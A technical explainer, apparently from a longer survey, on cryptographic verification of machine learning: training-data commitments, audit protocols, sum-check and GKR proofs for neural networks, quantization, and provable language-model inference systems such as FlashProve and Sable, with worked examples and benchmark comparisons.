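The prover must fix its commitment before it learns the challenge, as with the answer in Freivalds' check. If the prover had known that the verifier would pick X = 3, it could have committed to the weights 44, 0, 0 and 0, whose polynomial also equals 44 at that point.

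The same rule applies to test data. Luck and colleagues propose a protocol called commit-sample-prove, in which the provider commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and the provider proves its score on that data. This order prevents the attack described earlier, in which a provider fits its model to audit data it has already seen. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to this or similar attacks. Many of the schemes either suggest using public data or don't specify when the provider sees the test data.

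An auditor who checks only parts of a training run also has to keep the selection secret until the trainer has committed. Su and colleagues compute the seed for the selection as

ρ_aud = H("audit" ‖ root of the final model ‖ root of the saved states ‖ ρ_post)

where ρ_post is a public random value that appears only after the provider has posted both roots. Suppose that half of a long run is bad and the auditor checks 20 randomly chosen intervals. The selection misses every bad interval about once in a million tries. Without ρ_post, the provider could work out the selection in advance, change an insignificant digit in the model and try again until it got lucky. A million tries are cheap for a computer.

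Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reverse the roles by having the auditor choose the seed and commit to it before training. The auditor opens the commitment only after signing the last entry in the trainer's chain of commitments. The commitment's hiding property prevents the trainer from preparing for the selection, and its binding property prevents the auditor from changing the selection after seeing the trainer's record.

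A trainer also has to keep the data behind its commitments, because it can't recover a lost file from a hash. For a model with 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so saving the weights at 100 steps takes about 81 terabytes. If the trainer can't open an item the auditor selects, the auditor has to reject the run, because picking a replacement would give the trainer a reason to claim it had lost any item that looked bad.

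### What a commitment leaves open about the data

A commitment fixes which data a company used, but it can't establish that the data were accurate, lawful to use or free of poisoning. Suppose the cheque-reading company commits to a million photographs and the amount on each. Some of the amounts may be wrong, the company may have had no right to use the photographs, and a supplier may have slipped in images that plant a backdoor. The root would still be valid, and so would a proof that the company trained on exactly these records.

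Adding a licence to each record doesn't solve this, because the company fills in the licence itself. But it does make the company easier to hold to account, because the company can't substitute a more convenient licence if a court later orders it to open a record.

Proving that a record was absent is also difficult. If the tree stores its records in sorted order, the company can open two neighbouring records and show that nothing lies between them. This rules out only an exact copy, because changing one pixel of a photograph completely changes its hash.

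Duplicate records can also weaken privacy. When training adds random noise to protect privacy, the amount of noise is based on a limit on how many times each person appears in the data. A dishonest trainer can enter someone's record many more times than that, commit to all the copies and still follow the procedure correctly. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a separate key, and the trainer could prove that no key appears twice. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of forged data.

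### Connecting a commitment to the world

A company could show one commitment to the auditor and another to its customers. A public registry can prevent this by letting everyone check that they see the same one. Similar public logs already exist for website certificates, as described in IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the body that sets internet standards. Anyone can inspect these logs for suspicious certificates, and the eventual aim is for browsers to refuse certificates that are missing from them. Akgül and colleagues suggest that a notary could record the commitments to the dataset, the initial model and the training rules before training starts. A registry entry shows that a commitment existed by a certain date, but the notary can record it without examining the data.

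An authority that has examined a dataset can sign a description of it. In *ZKPROV* (2025), the provider proves that the description of its training dataset has such a signature, without revealing the dataset. For example, a health authority could sign datasets it had approved for medical models. The customer then has to trust the authority and its procedures, because a signature can be valid even if the data is bad.

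Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out another gap. The trainer produces all of its own commitments, so it could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place. They propose that the auditor install taps on the cables between the trainer's machines. Each tap hashes the traffic into its own Merkle tree, using SHA-256 because the traffic can reach hundreds of gigabytes per second. If the trainer claims one machine sent a certain number to another, that number has to appear in both the trainer's tree and the tap's. Undeclared training steps would show up as extra traffic.

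Nobody has yet built an open-hardware tap that is fast enough, or developed a standard way to match bytes on a cable to numbers in the model. A cheaper version would have the network cards sign the traffic, but then the auditor has to trust the cards' software and supply chain. Neither version can monitor what happens inside a single machine, where several chips may exchange data without using the network.

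## Turning a neural network into equations a verifier can check

After committing to its weights W, a company must prove that F(W, x) = y. Most proof systems accept only equations over a finite field, meaning whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime p. A trained network contains fractions, large matrix products and functions such as ReLU. The company must therefore replace the fractions with whole numbers, write each layer as equations, and link the layers so that the verifier has only a few numbers to check at the end.

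On the input (10, 9), the small network from earlier has first-layer values z₁ = 11 and z₂ = 8 before ReLU, and its score is 3.

### Whole numbers and rescaling

Quantization replaces a real number x with a whole number q close to S·x, where S is a scale factor. With S = 100, the number 12.34 becomes 1,234. Negative numbers are represented by adding the field's prime p, so −1 becomes p − 1. Multiplying two quantized numbers also multiplies their scales, so 12.34 · 2.5 becomes 1,234 · 250 = 308,500 at scale 10,000, which stands for 30.85. After a few layers the numbers would become too large for the field, so the network has to rescale them along the way.

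To move from scale Sx to scale Sz, *Certified but Private* computes qz = ⌊Sz·qx / Sx⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Finite fields have no operation for rounding. The prover therefore supplies the result qz and a remainder r, and proves that

Sz·qx = Sx·qz + r, with 0 ≤ r < Sx

Rescaling 12.34 from scale 100 to scale 10 uses the identity 10·1,234 = 100·123 + 40. The new value is 123, which stands for 12.3.

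The prover must also prove that r and qz are within bounds. Without a limit on r, it could claim qz = 100 with r = 2,340. Even with that limit, it could still cheat, because the equation only has to hold modulo p. If p = 1,000,003, then qz = 670,125 and r = 41 also satisfy the equation, since 100·670,125 + 41 exceeds 12,340 by 67p. The prover could then pass off 12.34 as 67,012.5. The proof must therefore also show that qz is small enough that neither side of the equation can reach p. The equation then holds modulo p only if it holds for ordinary whole numbers.

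The smaller the prime, the more care this takes. *ZKTorch* (2025), a compiler that turns models into zero-knowledge proofs, uses a 254-bit prime, which leaves ample room for any value inside a network. *Sable* uses a 31-bit prime, about 2.1 billion, because each value fits in one machine word and the arithmetic is much faster. But a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, about a quarter of that prime, so every equation in *Sable* needs its own bounds. A missing bound leaves a gap that a cheating prover could exploit, a type of bug discussed again under checking the proof system itself.

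### Matrix products by sum-check

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to see the result of every matrix product. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, avoids this. For example, it can prove that 2·10 + (−1)·9 = 11, the first output of the small network.

The weights 2 and −1 are the values of the polynomial w(t) = 2 − 3t at t = 0 and t = 1. The inputs 10 and 9 are the values of a(t) = 10 − t at the same points. The product of the two polynomials is

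g(t) = (2 − 3t)(10 − t) = 20 − 32t + 3t²

and the claim becomes g(0) + g(1) = 11. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover claims 11 and sends the coefficients 20, −32 and 3.
2. The verifier checks that the polynomial has degree at most 2 and that its values at 0 and 1, which are 20 and −9, add up to 11.
3. The verifier picks a random challenge from the field, say t = 5, where the prover's polynomial gives 20 − 160 + 75 = −65.
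4. The verifier computes w(5)·a(5) = (−13)·5 = −65 and accepts because the two results match.

A prover that claims 12 has to send a different polynomial, because the values of the true one add up to 11. The difference between the two polynomials has degree at most 2 and is not zero everywhere, so it is zero for at most 2 of the p possible challenges. For every other challenge, step 4 exposes the false claim. A cheating prover can reach this limit. For example, modulo 101, the polynomial 36 + 26t + 15t² has the values 36 and 77 at 0 and 1, which add up to 113, or 12 modulo 101. It agrees with the true polynomial only at t = 5 and t = 7, so this prover fails for 99 of the 101 challenges.

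Real sums have thousands of terms. For 4,096 terms, the protocol writes each position in the list as 12 binary digits and uses a polynomial in 12 variables, one per digit. This polynomial, the *multilinear extension* of the list, has degree at most 1 in each variable and equals the listed value when the variables are set to a position's digits. In the first round, the prover leaves the first variable free, sums over all combinations of 0 and 1 for the other 11, and sends the resulting polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks it as in step 2 and replaces the first variable with a random number. Each round removes one variable, and after 12 rounds the verifier needs the values of the two polynomials at only one random point.

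*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) restates the classical bound on cheating. For a polynomial in v variables, with degree at most d in each, a verifier that draws its challenges from a set S accepts a false claim with probability at most vd/|S|. A sum of 4,096 terms has 12 variables, so with degree 2 the bound is 24/|S|. *Sable* draws these challenges from an extension of its field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, since 2³¹ possible challenges would be too few.

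One sum-check can also cover a whole matrix product C = AB. The verifier picks a random point at which to evaluate the polynomial for C, and the prover shows that the value matches the corresponding combinations of A's rows and B's columns. For n × n matrices, the prover's extra work grows only with n², so matrix products add comparatively little to the proving time.

### ReLU, softmax and normalization

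Sum-check works on polynomials, and ReLU is not one. But y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0 and y·(y − z) = 0

The last condition forces y to be either 0 or z, and the other two require it to be the larger of the two. In a finite field "at least 0" has no direct meaning, so the prover instead gives a *range proof*, which shows that the number lies between 0 and some limit far below p. If a prover claimed that ReLU(−9) is −9, the result would become p − 9 in the field, which is far outside the range.

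Exponentials and square roots have no such short description, so the designers publish a table of pairs (z, f(z)) for every input z that can occur. The prover uses a *lookup argument* to show that every pair in its hidden list appears in the public table. A range proof can use the same method, with a table that lists the numbers from 0 to the limit.

*Sable* uses a lookup argument called LogUp. The prover commits to its list a₁, …, a_N and to a count m(v) of how often each table entry v occurs in it. The verifier then picks a random Z, and the prover shows that

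1/(Z − a₁) + … + 1/(Z − a_N) = the sum over all table entries v of m(v)/(Z − v)

Suppose the list is 3, 1, 3 and the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3. The counts are 0, 1, 0 and 2, and at Z = 5 both sides equal 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 5/4. If the list contained a 7, the left side would have a term 1/(Z − 7) matching no table entry, and the two sides would agree for very few values of Z. For tables of pairs, the prover first uses a random coefficient to combine each pair into one number.

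LogUp fails if the list is too long. A cheater who includes p copies of a false value a adds p/(Z − a) to the left side, which is zero modulo p, so the false entries do not change the sum. In *Sable*, a proof for 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters makes 108 billion lookups, about 50 times p, so the prover splits them into 103 batches, each shorter than p.

Language models use softmax to set how much each earlier token influences the current one. It turns scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1, where weight i is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. *Sable* subtracts each score from the largest one and looks up e^(−x) for each difference x in a table. If the table stores 1,024·e^(−x) rounded to whole numbers, the scores 3, 2 and 1 give 1,024, 377 and 139. Dividing these by their sum, 1,540, gives weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which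 match the exact softmax to within 0.001. *Sable* does the division with a second table, of reciprocals, and a rescaling step.

The prover also has to show that M is the largest score. The table of exponentials has no rows for negative differences, so the lookups prove that no score exceeds M. The prover then only needs to prove that M is one of the scores.

Normalization divides a list of numbers by the square root of their average square, which keeps values from growing or shrinking from layer to layer. The prover gets the sum of squares by sum-check and looks up its inverse square root. A table of every possible sum would be enormous, so *Sable* writes the sum as 4^E·δ plus a small remainder, with δ between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶. The square root of 4^E is 2^E, so the table needs entries only for the 49,152 possible values of δ.

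### Chaining the layers

A verifier who checked each layer separately would need all the values that pass between layers. The GKR protocol, from *Delegating Computation* by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, avoids this by working backwards from the output. It reduces a claim about the output to a claim about one random point in the previous layer, and repeats this until it reaches the input, which the verifier knows.

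In the small network, the prover first claims that the score is 3. The last layer multiplies h₁ = 11 and h₂ = 8 by the weights 1 and −1, so the weight polynomial is 1 − 2t and h(t) = 11 − 3t. Their product, 11 − 25t + 6t², is 11 at t = 0 and −8 at t = 1, which add up to 3. At the challenge t = 4, the product is 7 and the weight polynomial is −7, so the verifier now needs evidence that h(4) = −1.

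The ReLU step comes next. In a full protocol, its proof would end in a claim about z₁ and z₂ at a fresh random point. In this example, z₁ and z₂ are both positive, so h = z, and we can keep the point 4 and the claim z(4) = −1.

The first layer has four weights, which are the values of W(s, t) = 2 − 3s − 3t + 6st when s and t are 0 or 1. Setting s = 4 combines the two rows of weights into one, W(4, t) = −10 + 21t. The claim z(4) = −1 then means W(4, 0)·10 + W(4, 1)·9 = −100 + 99 = −1. A second sum-check, with the polynomial −100 + 220t − 21t² and the challenge t = 5, reduces this to the claim that W(4, 5)·a(5) = 475. The verifier computes a(5) = 5 from the input. The prover opens its commitment to the weights at (4, 5), which gives W(4, 5) = 95, and 95·5 = 475 as claimed. The verifier has now checked the whole network without seeing the values 11 and 8 that the first layer computes.

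*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this pattern to language models to prove how well a committed model scores on an auditor's texts. The proof for each layer turns a claim about the layer's output into one claim about its input and one about its weights. The auditor then checks that each layer's input claim matches the output claim for the layer below. Without that check, a prover could give a valid proof for every layer even if the layers used unrelated values.

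When two later steps use the same value, the verifier can end up with two claims about one layer, say V(u) = a and V(v) = b. GKR merges them into one. One simple way is for the verifier to draw a random number λ and continue with the single claim that V(u) + λV(v) = a + λb. The prover must state a and b before it learns λ, so errors in the two values are very unlikely to cancel.

In the original GKR protocol, the prover doesn't commit to any values between the input and the output. Modern systems for neural networks must commit to intermediate values, because lookup arguments need committed lists. For 16,384 tokens, *Sable* commits to about 600 billion values, too many to fit in one machine's memory. Working backward through the layers helps, because the prover can recompute each layer's values when it reaches that layer and then discard them.

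### Removing the interaction

In the protocol described above, the verifier answers every message with a random challenge. A *Sable* proof for 4,096 tokens needs about 506,000 challenges, far too many to exchange over the internet. The *Fiat-Shamir transform* replaces each challenge with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. In the first sum-check, the prover would hash the public statement, the commitment, the claim 11 and the coefficients 20, −32 and 3, and use the result as t. The verifier recomputes the hashes when it checks the finished proof.

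This keeps the order that every proof system needs. The prover can't fit its polynomial to the challenge, because changing one coefficient changes the hash and therefore the challenge. But the prover can now retry in private. With p = 101, a cheater who kept varying its polynomial would find a hash that lets it pass the check after about 50 attempts.

Bitan and colleagues state the standard result for an idealized hash function. If a cheater has probability at most ε of escaping a losing position in any single round, and computes Q κ-bit hashes, the cheater succeeds with probability at most about Q·ε + Q²·2^−κ. The second term is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. For *Sable*, ε is 2⁻¹⁰³, so a cheater who computes 2⁶⁰ hashes has about a one in nine trillion chance of success. The guarantee depends on hashing everything that matters. The later discussion of checking proof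 systems covers attacks on proofs that fail to do this.

### The mismatch with real hardware

The equations above describe exact arithmetic on whole numbers, but graphics processors (GPUs) run most models in floating-point arithmetic. This rounds intermediate results, so the final result depends on the order of the additions, as in the earlier example of 1,000 + 4 + 4. The proved computation is therefore usually not bit-for-bit identical to the one the GPU ran.

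Bitan and colleagues write that GPU programmers typically cannot control this order, so the same program may give different results on the same machine. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found a narrower problem. Two widely used programs for running language models gave identical bits every time when the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and way of splitting the model across chips were all fixed. The only exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in the order they arrive. The output is therefore nearly always a fixed function of its inputs, but those inputs include things a customer never sees, such as how many other requests the server was handling at that moment.

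In principle, a proof could follow every rounding step of the GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that follows these steps on an ordinary processor and exactly reproduces the results of several Nvidia chips, but it needs a 4-gigabyte table for a single exponential instruction. The A100's matrix units cut off digits after every 8 products, so a sum of 4,096 products has 512 such steps, and each would need its own range proofs. Fixed-point arithmetic needs to round only once, at the end of the sum.

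#### Fixed-point copies

Most systems prove the correct execution of a copy of the model that uses whole numbers. Liang and colleagues say they do this to avoid encoding floating-point arithmetic. The copy can be very close to the original. *ZKTorch*, for example, matches the standard accuracy figures on the models in MLPerf Edge, an industry benchmark for small devices.

If a customer gets a reply from the floating-point model and a proof about its whole-number copy, the two may disagree. *Sable* avoids this by having the provider serve the whole-number model itself, so the proof covers the reply the customer received, but this model is less accurate. The table compares four versions of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, MMLU is a set of exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

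| Version | Perplexity above the 16-bit model | Same most likely next token | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary 8-bit whole numbers | 1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| *Sable*'s provable version | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The losses on the two tests are small, but the provable version ranks a different next token highest at about one position in seven, and a single changed token can alter everything after it. About a third of the gap in perplexity comes from storing two kinds of intermediate values in attention, the queries and keys, with only 8 bits. Using 12 bits would close that part of the gap but add an estimated 30% to 68% to the proving time. The provable version also generates tokens more slowly, at 79% of the speed of the 8-bit floating-point model when serving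 32 requests at once.

The proof doesn't cover the conversion of the original model into the copy. For an open model, anyone can repeat the conversion and compare the commitments, but for a secret model the customer has to trust the copy's quality or test it. Rounding also matters in robustness proofs, because a certificate for the copy may not hold for the original.

#### Native floating-point checks

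Song leaves the provider's software unchanged and proves that its floating-point results are close enough to correct. The verifier accepts small deviations within limits that Song calibrated on five models. In those tests, the verifier never rejected an honest result across 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and 1.96 million rows of other operations.

That figure shows that honest providers pass, but not how much a dishonest provider could change while staying within the limits at every step. The system caught all 14 kinds of cheating that Song tested, but those tests can't rule out that a new kind would succeed. The proofs are also slow, and one for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song has not yet shown that this version of the system is zero-knowledge.

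#### Proofs for approximate arithmetic

Bitan and colleagues (EUROCRYPT 2026) change the sum-check protocol itself so that the prover and verifier work with real or complex numbers. The verifier accepts if the two sides of each check differ by at most a tolerance δ. Acceptance means that the claimed sum is probably within some larger distance Δ of the true one.

The argument about zeros is no longer enough, because a polynomial can be close to zero over a whole interval. Suppose a prover again claims 12 instead of 11, the verifier draws t between 0 and 1, and δ is 0.01. The prover adds 2(t − ½)² to the honest polynomial, which adds ½ at both t = 0 and t = 1 and brings the sum to 12. But the added term is below 0.01 whenever t is within about 0.07 of ½, so the verifier accepts the false claim about 14% of the time. Reducing that chance to one in a million would require a δ of 5·10⁻¹³.

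With many rounds, a cheater can also shrink its error a little at a time. Bitan and colleagues bound the chance of this using results on how often a polynomial can be small. The resulting guarantee requires high precision. For two lists of 2³⁰ numbers, Δ has to be 2¹¹¹ times larger than δ before the verifier catches a false claim even half the time. The numbers in the protocol therefore need about 111 extra bits, or 227 to reduce the chance of missing a false claim to 2⁻³⁰. Models usually run in 16-bit formats, which are far too imprecise for this.

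The Fiat-Shamir transform makes the problem worse. Over the complex numbers, a protocol with r rounds and total error ε has an error of roughly ε^(2/r) per round. With 30 rounds and ε = 2⁻³⁰, the error per round is about one in four, so a cheater who can retry in private needs only a few attempts per round. The method therefore suits interactive proofs better than proofs that a provider attaches to its replies. Bitan and colleagues also leave open how to build a polynomial commitment that tolerates approximation and how to extend their protocol from one sum to a whole layered computation.

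Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, address the layered case with an approximate version of GKR. Their guarantee uses two thresholds, Δ₀ < Δ, for the distance between the claimed output and the exact output. The exact output is that of the network in perfect arithmetic, not that of a rounded copy. If the distance is at most Δ₀, the verifier always accepts an honest prover. If it is more than Δ, the verifier rejects with high probability, however powerful the prover is. Between the thresholds, the verifier may accept or reject.

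The main danger is that small permitted errors add up from layer to layer. Das and colleagues set the tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error at the output remains detectable at every later step with high probability. They also keep all the challenges on the unit circle of the complex plane, where they can control how much a polynomial shrinks an error.

For a computation with S additions and multiplications, the prover needs on the order of S·log S operations once it has the intermediate values. But the precision that Das and colleagues prove sufficient grows as L·log S times a further logarithmic factor, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers and 2⁴⁰ operations, L·log S is 4,000, which suggests numbers thousands of bits long, although the bound may be loose.

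Das and colleagues prove theorems but do not report an implementation. Their circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so ReLU and softmax would need polynomial approximations or a separate method. For language models, a proof that every score is correct to within a tolerance doesn't always determine which token the model should have chosen. If the two highest scores are closer together than the tolerance, either token is consistent with the proof.

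## Proving that an answer came from a given model

FlashProve is an open-source research prototype that proves which language model produced a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced it in November 2026. Its developers work mainly at Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems for blockchains. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model, which is unrelated to the checking system *Maverick*.

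To check a reply, a customer needs the commitment to the model's weights, the input, the output and the proof. In the main test, the statement to be proved was only that the committed model gives its highest score to a given next token after a given prompt.

### Committing to the weights once

The provider first encodes the weights and computes a commitment to them. FlashProve uses hash functions for this instead of the pairings in KZG. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the commitment for Maverick takes about 39 minutes to compute and then serves roughly 16 million requests, so it adds very little time per request.

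孙 (2026) reports in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of the technical report, that the provider keeps about 2.15 GB of extra files. Each customer makes a one-time 6.24 MB download containing the commitment and two supporting proofs.

### Running the model and recording the steps

The provider sends the reply first and proves it afterwards. Separate hardware takes the full record of the request, repeats the computation and saves the values from every matrix product, rounding step and non-linear function. These values become part of the witness.

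Customers therefore don't have to wait for a proof before they read a reply. But if an attacker has tampered with the server, a customer may act on a malicious reply before the check fails. If the reply leaked confidential information, a failed check can't undo the leak.

The record is much smaller than you would expect for a model with 400 billion parameters, because Maverick is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Some of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, plus a shared expert that always runs. For each token, a small component called the router scores the 128 experts and picks one. A token therefore passes through only about 17 billion parameters, and FlashProve records only the experts that ran.

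The proof also has to show that the router picked the right expert. Otherwise, a provider could save time by sending every token to an expert that was already loaded, and each matrix product would still be correct. FlashProve checks the choice without revealing it to the customer. It also hides the weights and the intermediate values, but not the model's architecture.

The weights take up about 232 GB, more than an H100's 80 GB of memory. The prover keeps them in the computer's main memory and loads them onto the GPU in segments, so one GPU and about 290 GB of main memory are enough to run it.

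### Proving each layer

In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) requires a prover to show, for every matrix product, that the input equals the output of the previous step, that the multiplication is correct, and that the weights match the commitment. Wang built ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3, from many small proofs of this kind.

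The small network from earlier shows how Wang checks the multiplication. Its first layer turns the inputs 10 and 9 into 11 and 8. The first input has the weights 2 and −1, and the second has −1 and 2. With a random number z = 3, each pair of weights becomes a single number:

2 + 3·(−1) = −1 and −1 + 3·2 = 5

The inputs then give 10·(−1) + 9·5 = 35. The claimed outputs, combined in the same way, give 11 + 3·8 = 35, so the check passes.

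For 1,024 tokens and a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, this method reduces the number of constraints from about 17 billion to roughly 21 million. The prover can also reuse the proof for the weights' half of the calculation in later multiplications, but it must still fix each claimed output before it learns z.

Wang merges the small proofs in pairs until a single proof covers the whole network. Each new proof shows that the two it replaces were valid, and the final proof is the same size however large the model is. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLLM*, also divide the network into parts, but they do so to make proofs reusable. They designed a proof for each basic operation, so that a developer can assemble proofs for a new architecture from existing ones.

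### Checking the proof

A FlashProve proof for a window of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, thousands of times the size of the text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one. The customer needs neither a GPU nor the model's weights to check it.

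This is practical for an occasional check, but the downloads and computing time accumulate for a heavy user. A business that checked 1,000 replies a day would download about 19 GB of proofs and need nearly six hours to check them on a single thread.

### How fast proving has become

ZKML, a compiler from 2024, could produce proofs for a shrunken version of GPT-2. The table shows later systems. Xia and colleagues collected the figures for most of them. The figures for FlashProve and for VerInf, an earlier open-source system that also produced proofs for Maverick, come from 孙. The last column gives the proving time divided by the number of tokens.

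| System | Model | Parameters | Hardware | Reported result | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Large language model | 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 124 million | CPU server | 21.8 seconds for about 32 tokens | 0.68 |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 124 million | CPU server | 0.30 seconds per generated token | 0.30 |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | 124 million | CPU server | 174 tokens per minute | 0.34 |
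| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 270 million | CPU server | 86 tokens per minute | 0.70 |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens per second | 0.019 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, 17 billion active | One DGX Spark | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 51 |
| FlashProve (2026), one request | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, 17 billion active | One H100 GPU | 58 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 0.057 |
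| FlashProve (2026), 24 requests | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, 17 billion active | One H100 GPU | 223 seconds for 24,576 tokens | 0.009 |

The last column isn't a ranking. Xia and colleagues warn that the systems use different hardware, security levels, number formats and input lengths. They had to infer zkGPT's input length from the size of its matrices. Token counts also differ, since FlashProve's includes every token in the prompt, while zkAgent's covers only generated tokens.

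Researchers also disagree about what some of the older systems proved. Xia and colleagues list zkLLM and zkGPT as proofs of a full pass through the model. In *DeepProve* (2026), Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and say that zkLLM covers only components such as softmax. They present their own system as the first to prove complete replies efficiently, and it reaches 1,855 tokens per minute across several machines.

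The two Maverick proofs are easier to compare because the model is the same. FlashProve is about 900 times faster per token than VerInf for a single request and over 5,000 times faster for a batch. Some of this gain comes from the hardware, since VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. Proof size doesn't depend on the hardware, and it fell from 93.6 GB with VerInf to 18.78 MB with FlashProve. Checking VerInf's proof took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores.

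Comparing FlashProve with zkLLM by total parameters also exaggerates FlashProve's lead. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, close to the 13 billion in zkLLM's largest test. Measured by parameters used per token, FlashProve is about seven times faster for a single request, though it ran on a newer GPU.

Attestable, a start-up's system, is faster than FlashProve on a single request. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the start-up calls its figures alpha results. Attestable's window is 16,000 tokens long, compared with 1,024 for FlashProve.

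#### Why batches help

Most of the time FlashProve takes to prove a single request appears to be fixed. One request takes 58 seconds and 24 take 223, so each extra request adds only about 7 seconds to a fixed time of about 51. By this estimate, a batch of 64 should reach about 129 tokens per second. Razzaq reports measuring 123, though batches of that size are unreliable on an 80 GB card.

A fixed overhead makes sense because the prover has to load the weights and check them against the commitment however many requests there are. Xia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in proofs of fine-tuning, where the overhead of opening the weight commitments hardly changed between inputs of 64 and 2,048 tokens. Very large batches bring little further benefit because, at 7 seconds per request, the speed can't rise much above 140 tokens per second.

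### What the overhead is measured against

Anthropic says that proving takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) says this figure compares proving with running the model normally. 孙 specifies that it covers only *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. The difference matters because a model reads all the tokens of a prompt together but writes its reply one token at a time, which takes much more GPU time per token.

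The baseline is vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100s. Anthropic's team divided the work by the number of GPUs. For the same 24 requests, proving took 72 times as much GPU time as prefill. At the heaviest load tested, where vLLM works most efficiently, the ratio was 94.

A good argument for using prefill is that the reply already exists when the prover starts, so the prover can process the whole text at once, much as prefill does. The ratio therefore compares two ways of doing nearly the same computation.

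A provider deciding whether to offer proofs cares more about the total GPU time needed to serve a request. Suppose a request has 600 prompt tokens and 400 reply tokens, and writing a token takes five times as much GPU time as reading one. Serving the request takes as much GPU time as reading 2,600 tokens, while the prover processes 1,000, so the overhead falls from 72 times to about 28 times. With long prompts and one-word answers, the overhead stays close to 72 times.

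The ratio also leaves out the prover's 24 processor cores and main memory. The two sides used different number formats, since the prover ran an integer model made from 4-bit weights.

Even an overhead of 28 is too high for routine use. 孙 quotes a reader who asked who would pay for it. At present, the most likely buyers are people who need proofs for a small share of replies. Some may also accept a check with a weaker guarantee. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes one that ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass through Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

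### One token or the whole reply

The simplest way to prove that a reply came from a given model is to produce a separate proof for each token. This is very wasteful because every proof has to cover the prompt and all the earlier tokens again.

Once the reply is complete, a prover can avoid repeating the model's computation for each token. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the reply is "Paris" followed by a full stop. A language model's scores at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so one pass over the whole sentence gives the scores after "is" and after "Paris". The prover shows that "Paris" scores highest after "is" and that the full stop scores highest after "Paris".

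Gailly and colleagues use this approach in DeepProve. They explain that if the process of generating the reply were written as equations instead, either the number of equations would grow with the square of the reply's length or the equations would have to simulate a computer's memory, which also takes a lot of computation.

FlashProve can also check a whole reply. When Anthropic's team checked every token of the replies instead of one, the proving time did not measurably change. The system then proved about 39 reply tokens per second, which is lower than 110 only because the count excludes prompt tokens.

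The headline speed of 110 tokens per second comes from the test that checked one token per request. In that test, 24 proofs established 24 output tokens in 223 seconds. The prover processed all the other tokens but did not show that the model had generated them. If a provider used such proofs for long replies, it could generate the first token with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one. A customer therefore needs to know which tokens in the reply the proof covers.

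The prompt and the reply together must also fit into 1,024 tokens, which is too short for most work with documents or code.

### Which version of the weights

FlashProve's test used a third party's public 4-bit version of Maverick. Anthropic's team converted it to whole-number arithmetic, and the commitment covers the converted model, not the weights that Meta released. A provider that serves the 8-bit floating-point version would be running a slightly different model from the one in the proof.

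Small differences between the two versions can prevent an honest provider from proving its own reply. Suppose the versions prefer different tokens at 1% of positions, and these disagreements are independent. They would agree throughout a 300-token reply only about 5% of the time, so the proof would fail for the other 95% of such replies.

The provider can solve this by serving exactly the model it proves, as Sable does, and accepting any loss of speed or quality. It could also prove a looser statement, such as that every token in the reply was among the model's three highest-scoring ones. But a cheaper model's replies would often satisfy that statement too, because different language models tend to give high scores to the same tokens.

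### Hidden prompts, sampling and tools

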